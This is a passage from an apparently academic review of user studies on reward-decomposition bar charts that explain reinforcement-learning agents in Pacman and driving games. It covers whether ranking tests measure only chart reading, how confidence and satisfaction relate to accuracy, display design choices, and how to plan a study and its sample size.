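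When a question asks people to rank two reward components, the useful contrast is between those two. One way to find it is to use MacGlashan and colleagues' measure of influence to look for states in which removing one of the components would change the agent's action.

### Does the test measure chart reading?

The main objection to these experiments is that participants shown the bars may be reading the answer off the chart. The objection is strongest for Pacman, where Septon and colleagues based the answer key on the agents' Q-values and actions, and the bars show the same Q-values split by component. A participant could score well by naming the taller bar each time, without any idea of how the agent plays. One participant wrote that "the graph clearly shows the preference for normal pills".

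The next table shows how much this key differs from the reward functions. The points are the game's rewards multiplied by the weights the researchers gave each agent.

| Pacman agent | Normal pill | Power pill | First blue ghost | Order in the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal Pill | 1 | 5 | 20 | Normal pills, power pills, ghosts |
| Power Pill | 0.01 | 5 | 0.2 | Power pills, then the other two equally |
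| Blue Ghost | 0.1 | 0.5 | 200 | Ghosts, normal pills, power pills |

For the Normal Pill agent, the answer key is the reverse of the ranking by points per event. Someone who knew all three reward functions and ranked the components by points per event would get four of the nine comparisons right. The key is correct, but the test measures whether people know where the agent expects most of its reward to come from, which the bars also show.

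The objection is weaker for driving, where the researchers defined the agents' priorities by their reward functions. A person who reads the bars correctly can still give the wrong answer there, because a bar's height is not the reward weight. The bars' advantage was clearer in Pacman, which fits this difference, but that experiment also had more participants.

Amitai and colleagues describe Agent 1's first preference in the driving task as changing lanes and its second as the right-most lane. The agent's reward function has the opposite order, with 3 points for changing lanes and 8 for the right-most lane. This may be a slip in the text, but the answer key needs checking. The combined display produced its largest improvement for this agent, so it matters which order counted as correct.

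Septon and colleagues raise a version of the objection. They suggest that one reason highlighted states added so little is that reward decomposition "may have been too suited for our experimental task".

The display is meant to show an agent's priorities, so it isn't a flaw that it makes them easy to read. An owner who wants to know what an agent expects to gain needs a readable chart, and the groups without bars did badly by watching the agent alone. This is a good defence of the bars as a display, but it doesn't show that people with bars formed an accurate mental model. As Septon and colleagues reason, people with a correct mental model should be able to rank the components, but people can also rank them correctly without one.

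The Ms. Pac-Man study by Towers and colleagues shows that people can read a display without understanding the agent. People who saw the rewards an agent expected over its next 40 steps identified the goal of losing a life 50.5% of the time. It was the only goal with negative rewards, so they could recognize it from the minus sign. For the other three goals, they had to work out what the size and timing of the rewards meant, and their accuracy averaged about 30%, against 25% for guessing.

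Researchers could measure how much of the ranking score comes from chart reading without recruiting participants. A simple program could add up each component's bars over the states shown and always choose the component with the larger total. If it scored perfectly in Pacman but poorly in driving, chart reading would explain much of people's success with the bars in Pacman and some of their mistakes in driving.

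*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) shows why such a baseline is useful. In the study, language models used explanations to predict a text classifier's output. The researchers replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1" so that the models could not solve the task directly. They then added a dummy explanation that only revealed which real class each label stood for. It outscored every genuine explanation of the same type, though it contained nothing about how the classifier worked. Ranking tests use people instead of language models but have the same weakness, because a sentence listing the agent's priorities would presumably beat any chart. Gyevnar and Towers similarly argue that tests of an agent's goal lose their purpose if the explanation fully describes the goal.

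### Taking the chart away

A transfer test would help decide the matter. People would study an agent with the bars, then answer questions about new situations without them. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) based their method on this separation. Their learners, which were also programs, saw explanations during training but not during the test, because an explanation shown during the test can leak the answer.

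For the driving agents, one group would study still images with bars, and another would study the same images without bars. A third group would see the images and a sentence listing the agent's priorities in order. Everyone would then see pairs of short drives on new stretches of road and choose the drive in each pair that earns the agent more points.

The pairs of drives can be designed to reveal how much people know about the agent's rewards. Suppose one drive gives the Fast and Furious agent three speed rewards of 8 each, and the other gives it four lane-change rewards of 5 each. Ignoring discounting and other rewards, the first drive wins by 24 to 20, and a person who knows only how the agent ranks its rewards will probably choose correctly. With five lane changes, the second drive wins by 25 to 24. The ranking alone would now lead a person to the wrong answer, and choosing correctly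 requires a good idea of the rewards' relative sizes.

If people who studied the bars chose better than people who studied only the images, they would have learned something they could use. If they ranked the components better but chose no better, the ranking score would mostly reflect chart reading. The group that read the sentence is a check on the test. If even they did no better on pairs where the ranking gives the right answer, the new questions would be too hard to show what anyone had learned.

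An easier alternative is to show some participants only the bar charts, with no picture of the road or maze. If they rank the agent's priorities as well as participants who see both, then those who saw both didn't need to connect the bars with the agent's behavior to do the task. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) similarly checks whether a reader can get the answer from an explanation alone, and treats explanations that give the answer away separately from the rest.

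In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) trained three Pacman agents on different reward functions and showed people images of how a situation would have to change for the agent to act differently. They cropped out the score and remaining lives so that people couldn't see which agent did best. They asked people about each agent's strategy and also had them choose agents for two jobs, surviving and collecting points. Choosing an agent for a job requires people to apply what they have learned, although a chart still on the screen could give away that answer too.

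Two results suggest that the bars' advantage would shrink in a transfer test. In the tank experiment, people predicted each attack before they saw its chart, and the bars produced no clear overall improvement. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), people could edit examples and watch how a text classifier's predictions and explanations changed. When they later predicted its output on new examples, they did only slightly better than guessing, and no better than people who had never seen the explanations. This was true even for a simple linear model, which researchers usually consider easy to understand.

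## Whether people's confidence and satisfaction follow their scores

Hoffman and colleagues hypothesized in 2018 that explanations which are both good and satisfying lead to good mental models. They have independent researchers assess goodness with a checklist, while users report their own satisfaction. An explanation that satisfies users but teaches them nothing wouldn't contradict the hypothesis, because it isn't good. But it would mislead anyone who takes high satisfaction as evidence of a good mental model.

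### The satisfaction scale

Hoffman and colleagues' scale has eight statements, which people rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The first is about whether they understand how the system works. The others are about whether the explanation is satisfying, detailed enough, complete and useful for their goals, and whether it shows how to use the system, how accurate the system is and when to trust it.

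The researchers asked 35 people at a meeting on explainable AI whether each of nine draft statements was essential to measuring satisfaction. They dropped one about irrelevant details, which many people found confusing. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely answers to the statements agree, was 0.86, which is high. Eight volunteers then used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of familiar technology such as cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, but the difference was not statistically significant (p < .08).

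The test with volunteers is weak evidence for the published scale. Eight statements worth up to 5 points each can't add up to more than 40, so the volunteers must have used a different version. More importantly, the researchers never compared the ratings with a test of what people had learned. People can answer consistently, and prefer a clear explanation to a sparse one with errors, without knowing how well they understand the system.

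Septon and colleagues adapted the scale for reward bars. They used five statements with seven-point ratings, including the one about irrelevant details that Hoffman's team had dropped. Two of the five are about whether the display was useful for the survey tasks, which is different from whether people felt they understood the agent. People also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Amitai and colleagues used similar measures.

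### Ratings beside accuracy

In Septon's driving experiment, bars improved people's rankings of the agents' priorities, but confidence and satisfaction did not differ between the groups. In Pacman, satisfaction averaged between 5.34 and 5.39 in the three groups that saw bars, highlighted states or both, and 4.93 in the group that saw neither.

This is weak evidence that people recognised a helpful display, because people who watched highlighted videos without bars were about as satisfied as people who saw bars, even though the bars led to much more accurate rankings. The paper also gives no significance test for the gap of about 0.4 points. Septon and colleagues conclude that the better performance with bars did not raise the subjective ratings.

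Amitai and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of correct rankings, satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 7, and confidence on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Display | Study 1 accuracy | Study 1 satisfaction | Study 1 confidence | Study 2 accuracy | Study 2 satisfaction | Study 2 confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain summary videos | 0.31 | 5.40 | – | – | – | – |
| Counterfactual videos | 0.42 | 4.90 | 4.04 | 0.40 | 5.16 | 3.93 |
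| Reward bars | 0.45 | 5.06 | 3.80 | 0.48 | 5.06 | 4.02 |
| Both | 0.64 | 5.29 | 4.03 | 0.63 | 5.04 | 3.83 |

In study 1, the least accurate group, which saw plain videos, was the most satisfied. None of the differences in satisfaction or confidence was significant, so this doesn't show that people like plain videos best. The displays could still differ in how satisfying they are. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1 point, the margin of error for groups of this size would be about half a point in either direction. But a questionnaire that could replace the ranking test should have picked up the difference between ranking scores of 0.31 and 0.64, and this one didn't.

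One likely reason is that everyone in study 1 saw only one type of display, so people who watched plain videos had nothing to compare them with.

In study 2, 49 participants each saw and ranked the other three displays. Of these, 28 (57%) ranked the counterfactual videos first and 26 (53%) ranked the combined display last, although it produced the most accurate answers. If people had no preference, about 16 would have ranked it last, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

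The combined display always came last in the session, when people may have been tired. Amitai and colleagues suggest that it caused mental overload, and one participant called the combination "too confusing for me". Another found the two displays helpful together and more confusing apart. The dislike may also have been mild, since satisfaction with the three displays differed by only 0.12 points and people ranking them had to put one last, however small the difference.

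### Two questions about confidence

All of these results concern whether better displays get higher average ratings. Whether people are more confident in the answers they get right is a separate question. The invented groups below show that the two questions can have different answers.

| Group | Share correct | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
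| A | 30% | 5.0 | 3.57 | 4.0 |
| B | 60% | 4.6 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| C | 30% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| D | 60% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

For group B, average confidence is 0.6 × 4.6 + 0.4 × 3.1 = 4.0. Group A has the same average but gets half as many answers right. In both groups, people are about one and a half points more confident when they are right, so an agent's owner could use their confidence to decide which answers to check. A researcher who looked only at the averages would miss this and conclude that confidence has nothing to do with accuracy.

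Groups C and D show the reverse. The more accurate group is more confident on average, but a person's confidence in an answer does not predict whether that answer is correct.

People's average confidence also depends on how readily they choose high ratings. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* treats the average as a measure of this tendency, called *metacognitive bias*, and argues that measures of how well people judge their own answers should not depend on it.

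Septon's and Amitai's published analyses compare average ratings between displays. Both teams recorded confidence for each answer, so they could also use their existing data to check whether people were more confident when they were right. Towers and colleagues later cited Septon's experiments as part of the evidence that self-reports have little or no correlation with accuracy, but comparing group averages can't establish that. They also incorrectly described Septon's task as choosing the better of two agents.

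### Measuring whether people know when they are right

*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) separates two abilities. *Sensitivity* is how well a person's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. *Calibration* is whether their confidence matches their chance of being right. Suppose someone is right half the time and reports 90% confidence in every right answer and 80% in every wrong one. That person has perfect sensitivity but is badly overconfident.

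It may seem natural to measure sensitivity by correlating confidence with accuracy. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn that response biases can distort such correlations, and they review alternatives, including some that use receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves. One of these, the area under the type 2 ROC curve, is easy to calculate by hand:

1. Pair every right answer with every wrong answer.
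2. Count 1 if the right answer has the higher confidence, ½ if the two are tied, and 0 otherwise.
3. Divide the total by the number of pairs.

The area is 0.5 if confidence is unrelated to whether answers are right, and 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. For example, if the right answers have confidence 5 and 4 and the wrong ones 4 and 2, the four pairs of right and wrong answers score 1, 1, ½ and 1, so the area is 3.5/4, or 0.875. As *Measuring metacognitive performance* explains, a general preference for high or low ratings doesn't affect this measure. But the area tends to be larger when the task is easier, so researchers should be careful when comparing displays with very different accuracy.

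Calibration requires people to report confidence as a percentage, since a rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being right. For a ranking question with three possible answers, the scale could run from 33%, for a pure guess, to 100%. Computer scientists often summarise calibration with the *expected calibration error*:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

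The answers are sorted into bins by confidence. For each bin b, n_b is the number of answers, accuracy_b is the share that are right, and confidence_b is the average confidence. N is the total number of answers.

Suppose people report 80% confidence in 60 answers and get 27 of them right (45%). They report 50% in another 40 and get 12 right (30%). The error is

0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.29.

In this example people are overconfident in both bins, but the formula would give the same result if they were underconfident by the same amounts. A study should therefore also report average confidence minus accuracy, which here is 68% − 39%, or +29 points. The area under the curve for the same answers is 0.58, so people's confidence also distinguishes poorly between right and wrong answers.

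Small samples make the calibration error look larger than it is, because a bin with only a few answers will show a gap between confidence and accuracy by chance. Each participant in the ranking experiments answered only about nine to twelve questions, too few to measure one person's calibration error reliably. Researchers would have to combine answers from many people and account for the correlation between answers from the same person.

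### Confidence in the Ms. Pac-Man study

Towers and colleagues published enough detail to examine both questions. Each of their 100 participants tried to identify the agent's goal four times with each of four displays, and rated their confidence each time. They also rated each display as a whole after finishing with it. The first two columns of figures below come from the paper, and the others are calculated from its counts of right and wrong answers at each confidence level.

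| Display | Share correct | Rated understanding (1–5) | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.56 | 3.80 | 3.62 | 0.56 |
| Rewards expected over 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 | 3.26 | 3.27 | 0.51 |
| Statement of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 | 3.43 | 3.56 | 0.47 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 | 3.40 | 3.28 | 0.53 |

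The video was the most accurate display and had the highest ratings. But the display of expected rewards, which was second in accuracy, was rated lowest for understanding, overall confidence and ease of use. Towers and colleagues point out that it was the most technical of the four, since people had to know what a reward is and how an agent tries to maximise it. People need the same knowledge to understand reward bars.

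People felt they understood the statement of the next action almost as well as the video, even though their scores with the statement were close to chance. The wording of the question may be partly responsible. It asked how well the explanation helped people understand the agent's goal, but the answers ranged from "Did Not Understand At All" to "Completely Understood". Someone who understood the statement itself might have chosen a high rating without having any idea of the goal.

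The confidence ratings for individual answers were not much more informative. The area was noticeably above 0.5 only for the video, and even that result was borderline. With the other displays, people's confidence barely indicated whether they were right. When they read a statement of the next action, they were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers, but only 61 of those (28%) were correct.

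These areas combine answers from different people, some of whom tend to be more confident than others. Four answers per display are too few to measure each person separately. Several participants also said the survey or the explanations confused them, which may have made their ratings less reliable.

The time people spent predicted their accuracy somewhat better than their confidence did. Total time correlated with overall accuracy at 0.325, while the researchers describe the correlation for average confidence as very weak. The survey had no attention checks after the opening questions, so people who rushed through it may account for much of the correlation between time and accuracy.

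### Evidence from other kinds of explanation

Two earlier studies outside reinforcement learning also found that people's ratings don't always match their performance. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), 65 people judged the fat content of meals with help from a simulated AI. The AI explained its advice either by showing similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised. Most people (63%) preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and they trusted it more. But when the AI's advice was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time when shown similar meals and only 48% of the time when shown ingredients.

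Buçinca and colleagues also asked 183 other people to predict the AI's decision instead of judging the meals themselves. This time 62% preferred the AI that showed similar meals. The researchers suggest that predicting the AI's decisions forced people to study its explanations, so they favoured the easier kind, while people judging the meals could ignore the explanations and accept the advice. Ranking an agent's priorities also forces people to study the display, so their preferences in a ranking test may be a poor guide to what an owner would prefer when trying to fix an agent.

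Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, had 286 people answer questions with advice from a virtual agent. Seven groups saw different kinds of explanation and one saw none. Everyone then rated how understandable and useful the explanations were on a 30-item questionnaire. These ratings correlated at 0.56 with trust in the agent but only 0.15 with accuracy. Ratings also differed between kinds of explanation, while accuracy did not differ significantly.

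People who saw no explanations still gave an average total of 158, or about 5.3 out of 7 per item, on a questionnaire about explanations, which was higher than the 145 from people who saw the probability of each answer. They seem to have been rating the whole experience rather than the explanations, which may also help to explain why Amitai's participants were so satisfied with plain videos.

In a more recent experiment, ratings did not distinguish good explanations from empty ones, though they partly followed people's own performance. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people learn to choose the best age to start claiming US retirement benefits. One group received useful explanations, such as that a person with a long lifespan should claim later. Another received empty ones, which mostly repeated that the correct age was the best choice. A third received none.

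In the test that followed, choices were off by an average of 2.5 years after useful explanations and 3.1 years after empty ones (p = .0025). Yet the two groups were equally satisfied with the agent that gave the explanations. The researchers tested whether the difference in satisfaction was smaller than half a point on the seven-point scale and found that it was (p = .048). This is stronger evidence of similar satisfaction than the studies of reward bars provide, since those found only no significant difference.

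People who made smaller errors were more satisfied with their practice (correlation with error −0.39) and rated the explanations as more helpful (−0.32). But everyone saw the correct ages after each choice, including during the test, and gave their ratings at the end, so those who did well may simply have been pleased with their results. Without that feedback, the correlations might have been much weaker.

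### Why researchers should keep asking

Gyevnar and Towers argue that self-reports measure people's opinions of an explanation, not how useful it is in practice. They add that ratings may be more sensitive to the wording of questions and to who is answering. They still recommend collecting ratings alongside objective tests, partly because ratings may indicate whether people will adopt a display.

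An accurate display doesn't help someone who won't look at it. Suppose owners who ignore a display get 0.31 of rankings correct, like Amitai's plain-summary group, and owners who use one do as well as the group in study 1 that saw the same display, which is 0.45 for the bars and 0.64 for the combined display. An owner would then have to use the combined display at least 42% of the time to do as well as one who always used the bars, since 0.31 + 0.42 × (0.64 − 0.31) is about 0.45. If the people who ranked the combined display last would rarely open it, much of its advantage would disappear.

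Ratings also directly measure how much effort people feel a display takes. In the tank experiment, for example, people reported higher mental demand for bars. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that preference and trust may predict whether people intend to pay attention to an AI's explanations. Intention is weaker evidence than behaviour, so where possible a study should also record how often people open a display when they don't have to.

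Confidence is also worth measuring because, as Gyevnar and Towers point out, people with strong but incorrect beliefs about an agent may be worse off than people who saw no explanation. In Amitai's first study, people who saw only bars got fewer than half of the rankings right, yet their average confidence was 3.8 out of 5.

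## Choosing a display and planning a study

Most of the reward-bar experiments held several design choices fixed or changed two of them at once. A designer still has to decide whether to show bars, which actions and components to include, whether to use video, and when to show the display.

### Bars or plain reward weights

The simplest alternative to bars is to print the reward weights, such as 100 points for destroying an enemy fort. The list is the same in every state, and people don't have to infer the points from expected totals.

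In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, Sanneman and Shah compared direct information of this kind with a broad range of other explanation techniques, in scenarios with few or many reward features. Direct reward information worked well at every level of complexity. *Abstractions*, which group related features together, were the next most effective. But full or nearly full reward information was associated with higher workload. When there were many features, abstractions were associated with lower workload and better subjective ratings.

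In later experiments, Sanneman also varied how many tasks people did at once and how many agents they worked with. The results again suggested that complete information takes effort to process. Abstractions were a promising compromise if they suited the task and the user.

Direct information does well in these tests partly because someone who has just read the reward weights can answer questions about features and their order from memory. The overall finding compares types of information, so it doesn't establish how reward bars would do against a list of weights. Anderson's, Septon's and Amitai's groups never showed anyone the weights alone.

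A list of weights can also mislead people about the trained agent. For the simulated spacecraft of Juozapaitis and colleagues, the weights would not have shown that the shaping rewards drove almost every decision. The weights are better for checking what the designer asked for and the bars for finding out what the agent learned to expect, so an owner looking for a fault needs both.

### The chosen action or its rival too

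Bars for the chosen action alone don't show why the agent preferred it to the others. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works through an example from the Atari game Gopher, with one reward component for the gopher and one for the ground.

| Component | Left | Left and fire | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.882 | 0.486 | +0.396 |
| Ground | 0.683 | 0.730 | −0.047 |
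| Total | 1.565 | 1.216 | +0.349 |

The agent moves left entirely because of the gopher component, since the ground component slightly favours the other move. A person who saw only the bars for moving left would probably think that both components mattered.

Showing only the differences can hide losses that all the options share. Suppose every attack open to the tank would lose 100 points for friendly losses. The difference is then zero, so the chart doesn't show those losses, although the tank's owner would want to know about them. It is safer to draw both sets of bars and print the differences underneath.

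The designer also has to choose which alternative action to compare with the agent's choice. Amitai and colleagues used the agent's second-best action, which is easy to compute but may not be the alternative the viewer had in mind. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) let the user name the alternative by asking a question such as "why didn't you go up?"

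The case for showing a rival action is strong, but it rests mainly on argument rather than experiments. Anderson and colleagues showed the bars for all four attacks to everyone who saw bars, and Amitai's group added the rival's bars and a video at the same time, so neither study isolated the effect of showing a rival. Ahn (2025) studied explanations that are contrastive (compared with an alternative) and selective (limited to a few reasons), using cases such as a refused loan. The study treats their value as depending on the person and the situation, and it examines how people judge explanations, not what they learn from them.

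### All the components or a few

A chart of six reward components for two actions has twelve bars. Erwig's minimal sufficient explanation keeps only the few that decide the choice, but this makes close decisions look clearer than they are. The tank and driving experiments used full sets of components, so they don't show whether people learn more from the smaller set.

A chart with a single bar for "enemy fort destroyed" might also lead people to think less about friendly losses. When Merker and colleagues had a robot name one uncertain feature, the people teaching it concentrated on that feature, and their demonstrations varied more on the features the robot hadn't named, as if they had stopped paying attention to them.

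A display can also merge components into fewer bars. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, measured what people lose when a display merges rewards. In one task, people had to plan the most rewarding path through a five-by-five grid in which every square had a reward between −1 and 1. They saw a heat map that merged the squares into one to eight regions.

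The researchers described each map with two numbers. *Complexity* is the number of bits that the region gives about the original square. It is zero for a single region, one bit for two equal regions and three bits for eight. *Distortion* is the average squared error of the best guess of a square's reward, given only its region.

Suppose four squares are worth 0.8, 0.6, −0.2 and −0.4. If a map puts the first two in one region and the last two in another, the best guess for each square is its region's average, 0.7 or −0.3. Every guess is off by 0.1, so the distortion is 0.01. If another map pairs 0.8 with −0.4 and 0.6 with −0.2, both averages are 0.2 and the distortion is 0.26. The two maps are equally complex, but the second is useless for choosing a path because it gives both regions the same value.

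To make good maps, the researchers used the information bottleneck, a method that chooses regions Z to maximise

I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z),

where X is the square, Y is its reward, and I measures shared information in bits. Raising β penalises complexity more heavily and so produces fewer regions. The researchers also made deliberately poor maps, for example by dividing the grid into vertical strips.

After studying a map, people ranked features by importance and drew their best path. The path score ran from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best, which removes the distortion that a constant bonus caused in the 2021 formula. A second task replaced squares with colours. The table gives rank correlations from the 45 people who gave usable answers in each task.

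| Task and reward pattern | Ranking score and distortion | Path score and distortion | Workload and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, random | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Grid, smooth | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Colours, smooth | −0.47 | Not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, irregular | −0.40 | Not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

When Sanneman and colleagues combined the two reward patterns within each task, complexity was significantly linked to workload for both grids and colours. The evidence that distortion harms understanding is stronger, at least for rankings. But the rankings may have been easy to read off a good map, so the path scores are better evidence that people could use what they had learned.

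Designers can simplify a reward-bar chart by merging components, but the merged components should have similar consequences. If a designer merged enemy and friendly fort damage, attack A's bars of +40 and −30 would become a single bar of +10, and readers couldn't tell that the agent expects to damage a friendly fort.

Where an explanation appears may also matter. The heat map for the grid lay on the grid where people drew their path, but the colour map was separate and people had to translate it. Sanneman and colleagues suggest this is one reason path scores didn't follow distortion in the colour task. They also note that some people found the best path by guessing. The tasks differed in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of placement, but putting the bars next to the game takes little effort.

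### Still images or video

A video shows movement and consequences that a still image leaves out. In the study by Merker and colleagues, one person teaching the robot said that "seeing the path the robot thought was best" made its flaws easier to find and correct. But after watching, people were often wrong about which feature needed work.

*Assessing Policy Updates* found that people tend to assume that feedback has improved an agent. Side-by-side demonstrations chosen for a salient contrast helped to counteract this. The study's alternatives included clips of the same situation and of random situations, so designers who use video have some evidence on which clips to choose.

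There is less evidence on whether to pair reward bars with video or a still image, because the ranking experiments never changed the medium alone. A direct test would show two groups the same bars, one with a still image and the other with a clip of the same moment.

### Always visible or on request

A permanent chart puts the information in front of everyone, but it competes with the game for attention. A chart shown on request keeps the screen clear and lets people ask about the decision that puzzles them. Kim and colleagues took this approach with TalkToAgent, which can answer a question about expected outcomes by splitting the Q-value by component or by time.

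If the chart appears only on request, people have to suspect a problem before they look at it. When an agent lands safely for the wrong reason, its owner has no cause to open the chart. A sensible compromise is to keep the chart closed during routine operation but open it automatically when a component's predictions stop matching the rewards received, or when the bar for a penalty is positive.

This advice comes from reasoning, not from an experiment. Alabdulkarim and colleagues designed their explanations for use on request, but in their grid-world experiment the groups with explanations received them as part of the procedure. Anyone who tests an optional chart should compare everyone who could open it with everyone who couldn't, because people who choose to open it are probably more curious or careful and would probably do better even without it.

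### Components in words

Alabdulkarim's experiment is the closest test of a verbal display of reward components. Its 81 participants predicted whether an agent would go up or down on its way to a green goal, without knowing which coloured shapes were dangerous. The researchers chose the dangerous shapes after the first prediction, to make everyone's answer wrong, and then explained the agent's choice. Participants then made two more predictions with the same shapes dangerous.

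| What people received | Both later predictions right | Rated understandability (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence naming the source of reward | 18 of 21 (86%) | 4.38 |
| Sentence giving average Q-values | 14 of 21 (67%) | 3.28 |
| Heat map of the agent's values | 12 of 19 (63%) | 3.00 |
| No explanation | 11 of 20 (55%) | – |

The first group did significantly better than the group with no explanation, but its lead over the other two explanations wasn't significant.

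Two of the groups read sentences. One sentence named the dangerous obstacles, and the other compared two averages, such as 9.84 and 9.66. Reward bars also name the kinds of reward, so the experiment supports splitting the total, however the parts are shown. It does not show that words work better than numbers. To compare words with bars, a researcher would have to put the same components, actions and amounts into both.

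The method behind the sentences also has a flaw familiar from Hybrid Reward Architecture. Alabdulkarim and colleagues train a separate network for each source of reward, with the target

|R_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′),

where U_c is the estimated influence of source c and the maximum is over next actions. Each estimate assumes that the agent pursues that source alone. Because the rule drops the minus sign, even a danger counts as something to pursue. The estimate therefore indicates how strongly a danger is within reach, not how much the agent expects to lose. When the researchers combined the networks to predict the agent's moves, they were right 72% of the time. Agreement rose to 83% in critical states, where at least one influence was strong.

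Words don't necessarily reduce effort either. Merker and colleagues expected lower workload when the robot named the feature it was uncertain about, but didn't find this. People still had to guide the arm through the same number of demonstrations, which may have hidden any reduction in mental effort.

### A study from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether reward bars teach people something they can still use once the bars are gone. A driving game suits the purpose because its reward components are easy to name. Four agents would be enough, with these invented weights:

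| Agent | Speeding up | Changing lanes | Right-most lane | Crashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 1 | −30 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 5 | −30 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 8 | −30 |
| 4 (flawed) | 8 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

No single assumption about driving fits the first three agents. The fourth is a copy of the first without the crash penalty. It should still avoid most crashes, because a crash ends the drive and it can earn nothing more. But if the drive has a time limit and the agent can observe the clock, a crash near the end forfeits little reward. With one move left and a slow car ahead, speeding up causes a crash but still earns agent 4 the full 8 points. Agent 1 would get 8 − 30 = −22 for the same move, so it brakes. Reward bars should expose this kind of fault, because whenever the rejected action leads to a crash, that action has a crash bar for agent 1 and none for agent 4.

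The researcher would train the agents with decomposed reward Q-learning and compare the bars with simulated returns. The researcher should also watch the agents drive, because Towers and colleagues noticed that their Ms. Pac-Man agents sometimes made moves that served their goals poorly, and it would be unfair to mark participants down for failing to recognise a goal that the agent pursues badly. The researcher should finalise the answer key before anyone takes part.

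Each participant would join one of three groups at random:

- **Images only.** People see still images of the agent's decisions, with the chosen action and one rejected action marked.
- **Images and weights.** People see the same images with the list of reward weights.
- **Images and bars.** People see the same images with bars for both marked actions.

The study mainly compares images only with images plus bars. The weights group tests the simpler display, and its scores on the easier questions also show whether the test is too hard. All groups see the same moments for the same length of time and answer the same prompt, such as "What do you think decided this move?" Using the same prompt removes a difference between groups that made the results of the tank experiment harder to interpret.

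Excluding people who fail a comprehension check can bias a comparison between displays. Towers and colleagues removed people who got both opening questions wrong, and added a question about each explanation. Each participant used all four displays, so removing someone affected every display equally. If each display had a separate group, excluding people who can't read the bars would leave only the better chart readers in the bars group. The researcher should therefore screen everyone with the same simple questions before assigning them to groups. Later questions about a particular display can serve as practice, with the correct answer explained and nobody removed.

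People would then study six decisions by each agent, with the agents in random order. After studying each agent, they would take the transfer test without the bars and weights. For each of ten pairs of drives on unfamiliar roads, they would pick the higher-scoring drive and rate their confidence from 50% (a guess) to 100%. In some pairs, the answer depends on the relative sizes of the rewards. For agents 1 and 4, people would also predict the agent's move at the end of a timed drive.

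Participants then answer a repair question about each agent, "Which reward weight, if any, should the owner change?" Asking about all four agents avoids giving away which one is faulty and shows how often people find faults that aren't there. Participants should answer in their own words before they see a list of options. The question mostly tests memory in the weights group, because they saw the missing penalty printed as a zero, while the bars group has to infer the answer.

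Towers and colleagues list changes they would make to their own survey, and most apply here. They would describe the explanations better, spread attention checks through the session, and ask more questions about each explanation. They asked only four questions per display, so luck could change a person's score a lot. For someone who guesses every answer with a 25% chance of being right, the fraction of correct answers has a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 4), or 0.22. Twelve questions would reduce that to 0.125.

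A small pilot would show whether people understand the instructions and how much their scores vary. The final data should include every answer, with names removed, because others can make good use of detailed records. For example, *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) returned to the tank experiment to study how to measure people's predictions.

### How many people

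For a comparison of two groups, the usual formula is

n per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ².

Here δ is the smallest difference in average scores worth detecting, and σ is the standard deviation of individual scores. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance threshold of 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of a significant result if the true difference is δ. Assuming σ is 0.25, the formula becomes 0.98/δ².

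| Difference to detect | People per group | Where a difference of this size appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 28 | Combined display against bars alone, Amitai's first study |
| 0.14 | 50 | Bars against plain summary videos, same study |
| 0.10 | 98 | A cautious target |

The cautious target is the right one here because published differences are often larger than the true ones, since striking results are more likely to be published, and because a test without the bars is harder than one with them. Three groups of 98 make 294 people. If 23% drop out of the analysis, as in Septon's driving experiment, the researcher has to recruit about 128 per group, or 384 in all. Towers and colleagues paid each participant £5 for a survey that took a median of about 14 minutes. At that rate, a half-hour session for 384 people would cost about £4,100 before fees.

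Studies with yes-or-no outcomes need more people. In Alabdulkarim's experiment, 86% of the group with named reward sources made both predictions correctly, against 67% of the group with Q-values. For proportions, the sum of p(1 − p) for the two groups takes the place of 2σ² in the formula, which gives about 75 people per group. The experiment had 21 in each, so it is unsurprising that the difference was not significant.

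Testing whether two explanations reinforce each other is much more expensive. Suppose the displays are bars and video. The study then needs four groups, and the quantity of interest is a difference between two differences:

(both − video alone) − (bars alone − neither).

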